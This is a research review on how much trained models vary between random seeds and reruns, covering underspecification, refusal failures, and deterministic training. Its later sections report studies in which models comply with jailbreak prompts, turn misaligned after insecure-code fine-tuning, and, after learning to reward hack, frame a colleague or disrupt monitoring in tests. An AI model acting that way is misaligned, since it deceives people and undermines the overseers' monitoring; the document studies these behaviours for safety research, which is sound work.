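All 100 models failed on the passive sentences in the last row, which is consistent with a structural failure. But they all started from the same pretrained weights, so the cause could also be an accident of that one pretraining run. On the other two kinds of sentence, success depended heavily on the fine-tuning seed. Someone who fine-tuned BERT once and saw it fail on all three kinds could not have told which failures would recur.

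McCoy and colleagues offer an explanation much like underspecification, and later work supports it. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 models form two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate low-error regions of weight space, called basins.

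### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress test" for an evaluation on inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. For one stress test, they fine-tuned ten models, each with different initial weights, to detect diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, then tested them on photos from a type of camera absent from the training data.

Accuracy varied more between models on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The researchers found that the new camera's smaller test set (287 photos, against 3,712 in the ordinary set) was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007), although small test sets do produce more spread by chance. They also compared two models' predicted risks with how often patients had the disease. The match was nearly the same for both models on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

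D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings.

The stress test compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. Each model's score was the correlation between the difference in these two ratings and the share of women in the occupation. A model that ignored gender stereotypes would score about zero. The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and were only weakly related to performance on the ordinary task (rank correlation 0.21).

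Once the researcher has ruled out noise from a small test, a wide spread on the stress test with similar ordinary accuracy across runs indicates underspecification, because it rules out the other main explanations. If good performance on the training task had required the stereotype, all 100 models would have relied on it to a similar degree. If some runs had trained badly, their ordinary scores would have dropped too.

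### A speech model in 2026

More recent models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech transcription model, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six random seeds. The six models' word error rates (roughly, transcription errors per 100 words) spanned 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings and 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

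All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could change only the data order and dropout. With dropout off, 78% to 96% of the spread remained on the four fairness measures tested. Data order was therefore probably the main source of the spread, although the researchers didn't control GPU rounding differences.

They also checked directly for test noise by enlarging a test of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the margin of error for a single model nine times narrower. The standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. If the choice of recordings had caused the differences between seeds, those differences should have shrunk as well.

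The experiment deliberately varied how strongly the model compresses the audio. In a balanced comparison of three compression levels and three seeds, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. For the gaps between age groups and between men and women, compression explained about 90%. A single pair of runs could therefore be informative about how compression affects the age or gender gap but nearly useless for the ethnic gap.

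More training data did not reliably reduce the variation. Increasing the data from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings increased the spread between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Increasing it to 960 hours, with harder recordings included, made the seed matter much less relative to compression. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount, but the researchers could not separate the two with confidence.

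### Repeated pretraining

Fine-tuning runs that share a starting point may understate how much models would differ if developers repeated all of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten pretraining runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run covers about 300 billion tokens, and the seeds change both the initial weights and how documents are grouped into batches.

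Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds of the same size. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models pick each equally often, that corresponds to the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Two models with the same score would then disagree on more than a third of the test.

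Only two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models, and their loss had jumped suddenly during training. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked summary statistics of the weights, which departed from their usual path long before accuracy fell. But the statistics predicted final performance reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so they are more useful for diagnosing a bad run afterwards than for stopping one early.

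Suppose a developer had released one of the two unstable models and then retrained it without some suspect documents. If two runs in ten are unstable regardless of the data, the new model has an 80% chance of being stable even if the documents were harmless.

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each size to study when the models become alike. They compared the probabilities that two models, $p$ and $q$, assign to each possible next token $s$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

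$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. If one model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%, it is 0.37. Averaged over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | barely changes | almost nothing, so they treat all tokens as about equally likely |
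| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | how to use the preceding text |
| from 2,000 on | rises slowly, and faster in larger models | how to make better use of longer contexts |

Prediction error fell throughout, so the models were improving even while they grew apart. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, trained models differed more than untrained ones, because untrained models all give every token nearly the same probability. The five seeds include an unstable run at the largest size, so the convergence of the larger models isn't a result of excluding such runs.

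### Whether variation shrinks with scale

The convergence of larger models is the best evidence that variation shrinks with scale, but it concerns average predictions in models of at most 410 million weights. Other comparisons between sizes give mixed results. When the researchers in the speech study repeated the test with a model of 8 billion weights, its error rates on Common Voice spanned only 2.66 points. They used three seeds instead of six, which by itself would cut the expected span by about a third. The rest of the drop could be real, or the three runs could have been close by chance.

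Larger models can also vary more between runs, as the larger BERT did in the fine-tuning experiment of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with a larger one pretrained on some 300 million photos. On ordinary photos, the accuracy of both had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated photos the larger model varied less (0.8 points against 2.4), but on low-contrast photos it varied more (1.9 against 0.8), even though they repeated only its fine-tuning and retrained the smaller model from scratch.

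Variation between runs may not follow a single trend with scale, because it depends on how close a skill is to the limit of what a model can learn. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 seeds per network size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. One-layer networks never succeeded, so they didn't vary in this respect. Somewhat larger networks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. On this account, scale makes one skill reliable while harder skills become possible in only some runs. A larger model would then vary less on old tests but could vary a great deal on new, harder ones.

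Results for models with billions of weights fit this fairly well. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their initial weights. The models had largely mastered a test of everyday situations, averaging 70% with a standard deviation across models of 0.12 points. On programming problems, they averaged 12% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. But the programming test had only 164 problems, so much of that spread could be test noise.

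In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that changing the random initialization or data order shifted scores by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion weights. The best and worst of ten runs typically differ by about three standard deviations. For the 7-billion-weight models of Madaan and colleagues, that gap would range from under half a point to about 3 points across the benchmarks with more than a thousand questions. The two ranges overlap, and the experiments used different data and tests, so the results don't show that the larger models were more stable.

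A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), describes a design change whose benefit had been hidden by variation between seeds. Once the models trained on at least ten times as many tokens of better data, the change helped in every comparison. This held even at 1.3 billion weights, so the clearer result didn't require a larger model. It could reflect a larger benefit as well as less noise.

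Fine-tuning can still produce large differences between runs in a model with 35 billion weights. The three Greek-language models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The lowest-scoring model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so it may have lost some ability to follow instructions as well as to reason. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and the model uses about 4 billion of its weights for each token, so the result may not apply to models that use all their weights for every token.

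In large models, too, some training effects hold across seeds. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 and 32 billion weights to write programs. Rewards based only on small tests led the models to write more programs that were too slow for large inputs, while rewards based on stricter tests led to more programs that gave wrong answers. This trade-off appeared across random seeds at both sizes. The effect of directly rewarding a behavior can evidently be larger than the variation between seeds, even if small differences in benchmark scores are not.

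More and better data probably make ordinary skills more consistent between runs, but none of these experiments shows that scale removes variation on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers repeatedly pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights and repeatedly fine-tuned models of up to 35 billion. *Physics of Language Models* describes even its 8-billion-weight models as far below frontier scale. An investigator of a frontier model therefore has no direct measurement of how much a second pretraining run would differ, and stable scores on standard benchmarks are a poor substitute.

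## How much refusals and misaligned behavior vary between runs

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts still get them to comply. Suppose an investigator finds such a prompt and blames the model's compliance on something in the pretraining data. That claim would be hard to defend if a second pretraining run on the same data would have produced a model that refuses the same prompt.

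### Which prompts a model fails to refuse

Chang and colleagues measured how often two pretraining runs differ in this way. They started from 75 published base models with 1 billion weights each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 text corpora. The three runs on a corpus differ only in their seed, and the corpora differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. They tested every model on 3,212 prompts written to get around refusals, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

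This gives each model a list of 3,212 failure rates, and the correlation between two lists shows how far two models fail on the same prompts. To correct for sampling noise, the researchers estimated each model's reliability, which is the correlation they would expect between two separate batches of 20 responses from that model. The correlation $h$ between its odd-numbered and even-numbered responses is too low, because each half contains only ten, so a standard formula converts it to the value for 20:

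$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

They then divided the measured correlation $r$ between models $a$ and $b$ by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

For example, if $h$ is 0.82 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.90, so two identical models would correlate at about 0.90. Correcting for this raises a measured correlation of 0.73 to 0.81.

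| | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | Same corpus, new pretraining run | Different corpus and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| If one model fails on a prompt at least 90% of the time, chance that the other does too | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Second model's failure rate on the tenth of prompts that work best on the first, relative to the first model's | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

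A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 corpora.

The second row of the table shows how this could mislead an investigator. Suppose a model fails on some prompt at least 90% of the time, so the developer switches to another corpus and trains again. There is a 41% chance that the new model fails less often than that, but a new run on the old corpus would have had a 39% chance of the same result, so the lower rate is little evidence that the old corpus was at fault. The new model may also still fail often. On the prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run on the same corpus failed only about 7% less often.

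Unrelated models agree partly because some prompts are harder for any model to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, Chang and colleagues could subtract the average effect of each request and each template. On these prompts, the gap in agreement between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that share only a corpus then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So models from different runs differ most in which combinations of request and template they fail to refuse. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a corpus.

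The pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the other model from the same run by comparing failure rates. They found it every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. They identified the corpus of a model from an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. The pattern seems to come from the particular run rather than its seed, since repeating a run with its original seed produced a model almost as different as using a new seed did.

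These results don't show that pretraining data has little effect on individual failures in general. All 25 corpora are broad collections of text, and they weren't designed to differ in material that might weaken refusals. Removing a few thousand documents about one harmful request might change the response to that request far more than switching between two general corpora does.

### How often a model fails to refuse

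The corpus matters more for the overall failure rate. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rate over all the prompts and split the variance between models into three parts:

| Source of variance in the overall failure rate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

This is compatible with the correlations because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the failure rates. If one model fails on three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another fails 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, their failure rates are perfectly correlated even though the second model fails much more often. A corpus can therefore raise failure rates fairly evenly without changing which prompts elicit the most failures.

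So the experiment gives more support to "this corpus makes models fail more often" than to "this corpus is why the model failed on this prompt". Even the claim about frequency needs more than one run per corpus, because comparing one model from each of two corpora ranked the corpora in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. The intervals are also too wide to establish that the corpus matters more than the run.

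The automated judge labeled 53% of responses as failures to refuse, but after auditing its labels, the researchers estimated the true figure at about 28%. They therefore labeled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. The correlation was still higher between models that shared a pretraining run, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's labels for the same responses. This gap also hardly changed when the researchers replaced the safety data in post-training.

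The largest models in the experiment have 1 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. On the one corpus where the researchers also tested smaller models, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These results don't establish a trend with size. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which could make the post-training seed matter more than it did here.

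### Fine-tuning seeds and sampling seeds

Research on refusals also uses "seed" for the random draws behind a finished model's answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varies this sampling seed and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1.0, the model switched between refusing and complying on 19.4% of prompts on average, and even at 0 it did so on 7.8%. These figures involve no retraining, but they show that a single response is weak evidence that a retrained model has changed.

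Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets that contained nothing about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five different seeds, then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled in every combination, but the share varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, it was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though sampling noise probably accounts for some of that difference.

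To test whether the content of the training data was responsible, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the same instructions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. It fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than it had after fine-tuning on the human-written answers. This is good evidence for the type-level claim that, in this model, new content in the answers weakens refusals much more than the process of fine-tuning alone does.

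### Misalignment after training on insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples can cause broad and sometimes severe misbehavior, called emergent misalignment. After researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds. An AI judge scored up to 720 completions from each fine-tuned model on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest chat model they tested, scored 3.06 points lower after training on insecure code than on secure code with one seed, and 4.42 points lower with the other. For Qwen3-235B, the drops were 1.02 and 1.21 points. Only these two models had a significant drop under both seeds, which the researchers call consistent misalignment.

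That label makes some models look more different than they are. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower with one seed and 2.06 lower with the other. The smaller drop is nearly as large as Qwen's, but it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the researchers class the model as inconsistent. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's result depended more clearly on the seed. Insecure code lowered its score by 0.33 points with one seed and raised it by 0.37 with the other, and only the increase was significant.

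These significance tests compare the responses of two finished models, so a low p-value means those two models probably differ. It doesn't show that insecure code would have the same effect with other seeds. With two seeds per model, Schreiber and Goldstein can show that the effect varies but can't estimate its spread with any precision.

The choice of model had a clearer effect than the seed. Misalignment was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and it tended to increase with size (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o). This correlation comes mainly from the few largest models, and the researchers chose a different learning rate for each model, so size may not be the only cause.

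Changing the fine-tuning data also had a large effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned. This is unsurprising, because many of the test prompts also concern people's safety. But it means that finding no misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code doesn't rule out misalignment from other data.

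Even when misalignment recurs, it can appear at different times. Qwen3-235B last passed the test at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped training at step 20 would probably have drawn opposite conclusions from the two runs about whether insecure code was harmless.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its task, can also lead to broader misalignment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved in misaligned ways in unrelated tests. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI. It used coding problems with three flaws that let a model pass the automatic tests without solving the problem.

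In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway under most settings of a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In another version, the institute first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the flaws, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed.

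The resulting misalignment was much less consistent than the cheating. The institute used six tests, and most of the misaligned behavior came from two of them, which gave the models an opportunity to frame a colleague or to disrupt monitoring:

| Model after learning about the flaws from documents | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
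| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The seed barely changes the average but does change results on individual tests. One 32-billion-parameter model was more likely to frame a colleague than to disrupt monitoring, while the other did both equally often. Small test samples could explain part of this difference, but they are less likely to explain the 26-point gap between the two smaller models on the first test.

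When the institute describes misalignment as inconsistent, it mostly means that results differed between models and between tests, which doesn't measure run-to-run variation. Comparing its results with Anthropic's doesn't measure it either, because Anthropic used different models, training data and coding tasks, and the institute replaced the judges with a stricter one. Any of these differences could explain why the institute found less misalignment.

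The institute also ran a control with the same reinforcement learning but without the flaws. The 32-billion-weight Olmo was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. The synthetic documents had made the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. An investigator who saw only the finished models might have blamed all their misalignment on reward hacking, although some of it would probably have appeared anyway.

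Another group trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and the larger GPT-OSS model on more varied flawed coding tasks, without telling them about the flaws beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, but this produced almost no further misalignment on the same six tests. Fine-tuning them on examples of bad behavior instead did make both misaligned, so they weren't simply resistant to misalignment. This contrast comes from the training method and tasks, and it can't be used to estimate how much seeds matter.

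### Other reasons why results differ

Two experiments can also disagree because they measure misalignment differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most researchers reuse one small set of questions, and that the measured rate depends on those questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues instead tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models across 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways. An investigator who compares only overall rates could therefore conclude that two runs failed in the same way even if one model mostly deceives people and the other mostly seeks power.

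Emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor features of the data, which also complicates attempts to undo it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. The experimenters suspected an artifact of the data, so they standardized the examples while keeping their meaning. Further training could then make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The quick recovery had depended on how the examples were written.

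The starting model also seems to influence where misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues found that models' internal activity on the test prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. This fits the pattern in refusals, where models that share a pretraining run tend to fail on the same prompts. If this pattern holds generally, repeating only the fine-tuning will understate how much the details of a failure would change if the developer also repeated pretraining.

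### Preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Seeds can matter more in some kinds of post-training than in others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. They measured how often the model gave the Democrats' majority answer, out of the times it gave either party's.

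The models usually exaggerated the imbalance in the data. When 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave it 72% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers repeated this part of the experiment with three seeds, which changed the data order, the starting values of the added weights they trained, and the answers sampled during reinforcement learning. Models exaggerated the imbalance under every seed.

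The table shows how much the Democratic share varied between seeds. Each figure is a standard deviation in percentage points, combined across the 11 data mixtures:

| Training after pretraining | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimization | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

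Preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the variation in all three models. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled it in Qwen and nearly tripled it in OLMo, but reduced it in Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can vary more because the model samples its own answers, so different seeds lead to different rewards even on the same data. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the variation fell in Llama.

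Combining the methods gave no simple pattern either. Preference optimization before reinforcement learning reduced the variation to 3.3 points in Qwen and 3.7 in OLMo, but raised it to 3.6 in Llama. When preference optimization came last, the variation was 1.8 points in Qwen and 7.6 in OLMo. These figures are rough because they come from three seeds, so a developer who wants to know how much a particular procedure varies has to measure it.

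Such variation matters more when the effect being measured is small. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs, the difference between two runs on the same data has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If an investigator changed a few examples and the Democratic share moved by five points, the seed could easily be responsible. Switching from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic examples moved Llama's Democratic share from 0% to 98% after supervised fine-tuning, and a single pair of runs would be enough to attribute a change that large to the data.

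## Whether repeating a run with the same seed reproduces the model

The fixed-randomness view depends on an investigator being able to remove this variation by reusing the failed run's seed. But a seed doesn't control rounding, so training twice with the same seed, code and data generally gives two different models unless the developer takes further precautions.

### How rounding changes a run

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes to 0 but $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. In another example from the article, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals when they were shuffled and summed 10,000 times.

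GPUs split long sums among many processors. In one fast method, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny differences in timing. Calculating a language model's predictions rarely requires this method, and researchers who multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times got identical results. But training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Common software for the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, adds results in whatever order they arrive.

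Fixing the order of additions on one type of GPU doesn't fix it on another, because different types split up the same sum differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained a model on three types of GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged.

### How small differences grow

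Training then amplifies these differences. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen trained a network 100 times, each time after changing one bit of one starting weight. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.23 when all the initial weights were new. This instability was absent in linear models but appeared when a single layer was added between input and output.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when in training such a change matters. They trained an image classifier up to some point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then finished training both copies with identical random draws and deterministic arithmetic. To see whether the final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ lay in the same low-error basin, they calculated the training loss $\ell$ at points on the straight line between them. The barrier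 is the largest rise above what one would expect from the two ends:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier. Just 0.5% of the way through, the same small changes had much less effect, and after the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced a barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and increasing the learning rate more slowly reduced the instability at the start but did not remove it. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern with a change of about $10^{-7}$.

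This is compatible with Summers and Dinneen's finding that models vary almost as much when randomness begins a tenth of the way through training, because they let the randomness continue to the end, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical. Two networks can also disagree on individual images even when there is no barrier between them. Since rounding differences can arise at every step, a developer who wants an exact repeat has to prevent them throughout training.

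### Language models retrained from the same seed

Chang and colleagues measured how quickly such differences grow in a language model with 1 billion weights. They trained it three times for 100 steps, with the same seed, code, initial weights and type of GPU. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between runs. The overall difference was about 0.00025% of the size of the weights, and by step 100 it had grown to about 2%. The training log showed the loss to only four digits, so no difference appeared there before step 7.

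They then repeated one of the published pretraining runs in full, twice, with its original seed. The initial weights matched the published ones exactly. By the end of training, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

Distant weights can still produce similar behavior, so the researchers gave the reruns the same safety training as the other models and compared which prompts they failed to refuse:

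| What the two models share | Corrected correlation of their failure rates |
|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The corpus and the pretraining seed | 0.844 |
| The corpus only | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed therefore gave only about 18% of the extra agreement that sharing a run did. Even this small gain may not come from the seed, because the first rerun also agreed slightly more with the published models from other seeds than those models agreed with each other on average. On harmless prompts, models from the same seed agreed less (0.819) than models from different seeds (0.851).

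Chang and colleagues also trained one model with the original run's initial weights and another run's data order, and a second with that other run's initial weights and the original's data order. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Each figure averages just two pairs of pretraining runs, which may be too few to detect a modest effect.

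When a rerun doesn't reproduce a failure, the developer may also wonder whether the settings were wrong. The loss is a poor way to check. In a test on a model with 150 million weights, Chang and colleagues expected the rerun's prediction error on held-out text to stay within 1% of the published run's, but it differed by up to 4.7%. Two of their own runs from one seed differed by at least as much, so the mismatch wasn't evidence of a mistake. They instead checked the initial weights and the data order directly. The final losses of the full-size reruns were within the normal range for different seeds, although the models refused different prompts.

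Suppose the developer removes the forum posts, trains again with the failed run's seed, and gets a model that gives sound medical advice. Unless the developer also makes the training arithmetic reproducible, this is hardly better evidence that the posts caused the failure than the same result with a new seed.

### Software that repeats a run exactly

Chang and colleagues did not use deterministic settings, but developers can train very large models with them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its developers wrote software for pretraining, post-training and inference (running the finished model) that gives identical results each time. In the backward pass through attention, for example, each processor keeps its own subtotal, and a later step adds the subtotals in a fixed order. The developers describe the slowdown as minimal and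 say that determinism helps them find the causes of sudden jumps in the training loss.

How much deterministic training slows a run depends on how well engineers have adapted the software. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that deterministic mode in one widely used program slows the backward pass through attention by up to 37.9%. They found that processors spend much of the lost time waiting to add their results in a fixed order. By rearranging the work, they made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. Fixing the order usually slows the other parts of training only a little, so the whole run slows by a smaller percentage. They also write that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry.

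Reproducing a reinforcement learning run also requires deterministic inference, because the model's answers become its training data. Inference software handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Detent* (2026) presents a way to make results independent of batch size at close to normal speed.

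In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. Thinking Machines made these probabilities match exactly in one experiment. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends this to cases where the two programs split the model across different numbers of GPUs.

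An exact repeat usually requires the same hardware too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference gave identical results when runs used the same GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three types of GPU, but only for the model's linear layers.

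Srivastava and colleagues repeated training runs exactly on different types of GPU. Their method calculates with extra digits and then rounds, which usually removes the small differences between GPUs. Sometimes a result lies so close to the boundary between two rounded values that one GPU would round up and another down. The original trainer therefore records which way it rounded wherever this might matter, and whoever repeats the run rounds the same way. The researchers tested the method on an image model with 23 million weights and the language model GPT-2 with 117 million, both far smaller than current chatbots.

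The method is meant for auditors who suspect that a company trained a model dishonestly. The auditor and the company each store short fingerprints of their checkpoints, and a binary search finds the first step at which the two runs differ. Someone investigating a failure could use the same technique to confirm that a rerun with the forum posts still included matches the original. It would make sense to repeat the run without the posts only after confirming that match.

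None of this can reproduce a run made without such precautions. The order of its additions depended on timing that nobody recorded, and the method of Srivastava and colleagues requires a log from the original run. Even a complete record of the order might not show what would have happened without the posts, because different data could have changed the timing. Deterministic software avoids this problem by setting the order with a rule that the developer can apply to any dataset.

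### Removing data is also a disturbance

Even if the developer can repeat the failed run exactly, deleting the forum posts, whatever they were about, disturbs the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues tested a very similar disturbance by adding a tiny fraction of the update from another randomly chosen batch. At the start of training, a change about 0.01% as large as the initial weights was enough to lead to a different solution.

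This affects what an exact counterfactual can prove. Suppose 30% of runs fail with or without the posts, and removing the posts early has the same effect as drawing a new run. Then 70% of the failed runs would not have failed without the posts, even though the posts don't affect the failure rate.

Deleting unrelated documents with the same random draws can reveal this, but one such control isn't enough. In the example, there is a 21% chance that removing the posts prevents the failure and removing one unrelated batch doesn't. If the developer tries five unrelated batches separately, there is only about a 0.2% chance that the failure still occurs after every deletion. If it does, and removing the posts prevents it, the posts' content is a much more likely explanation.

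Measurements of how individual training examples influence a model show the same problem. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the usual definition of an example's influence, the change in the model when that example is left out, assumes deterministic training. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), scores from leaving out one example at a time had average correlations of at most about 0.15 between runs with different initial weights, data orders or batch sizes. *f-INE* (2025) describes an example whose estimated influence was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

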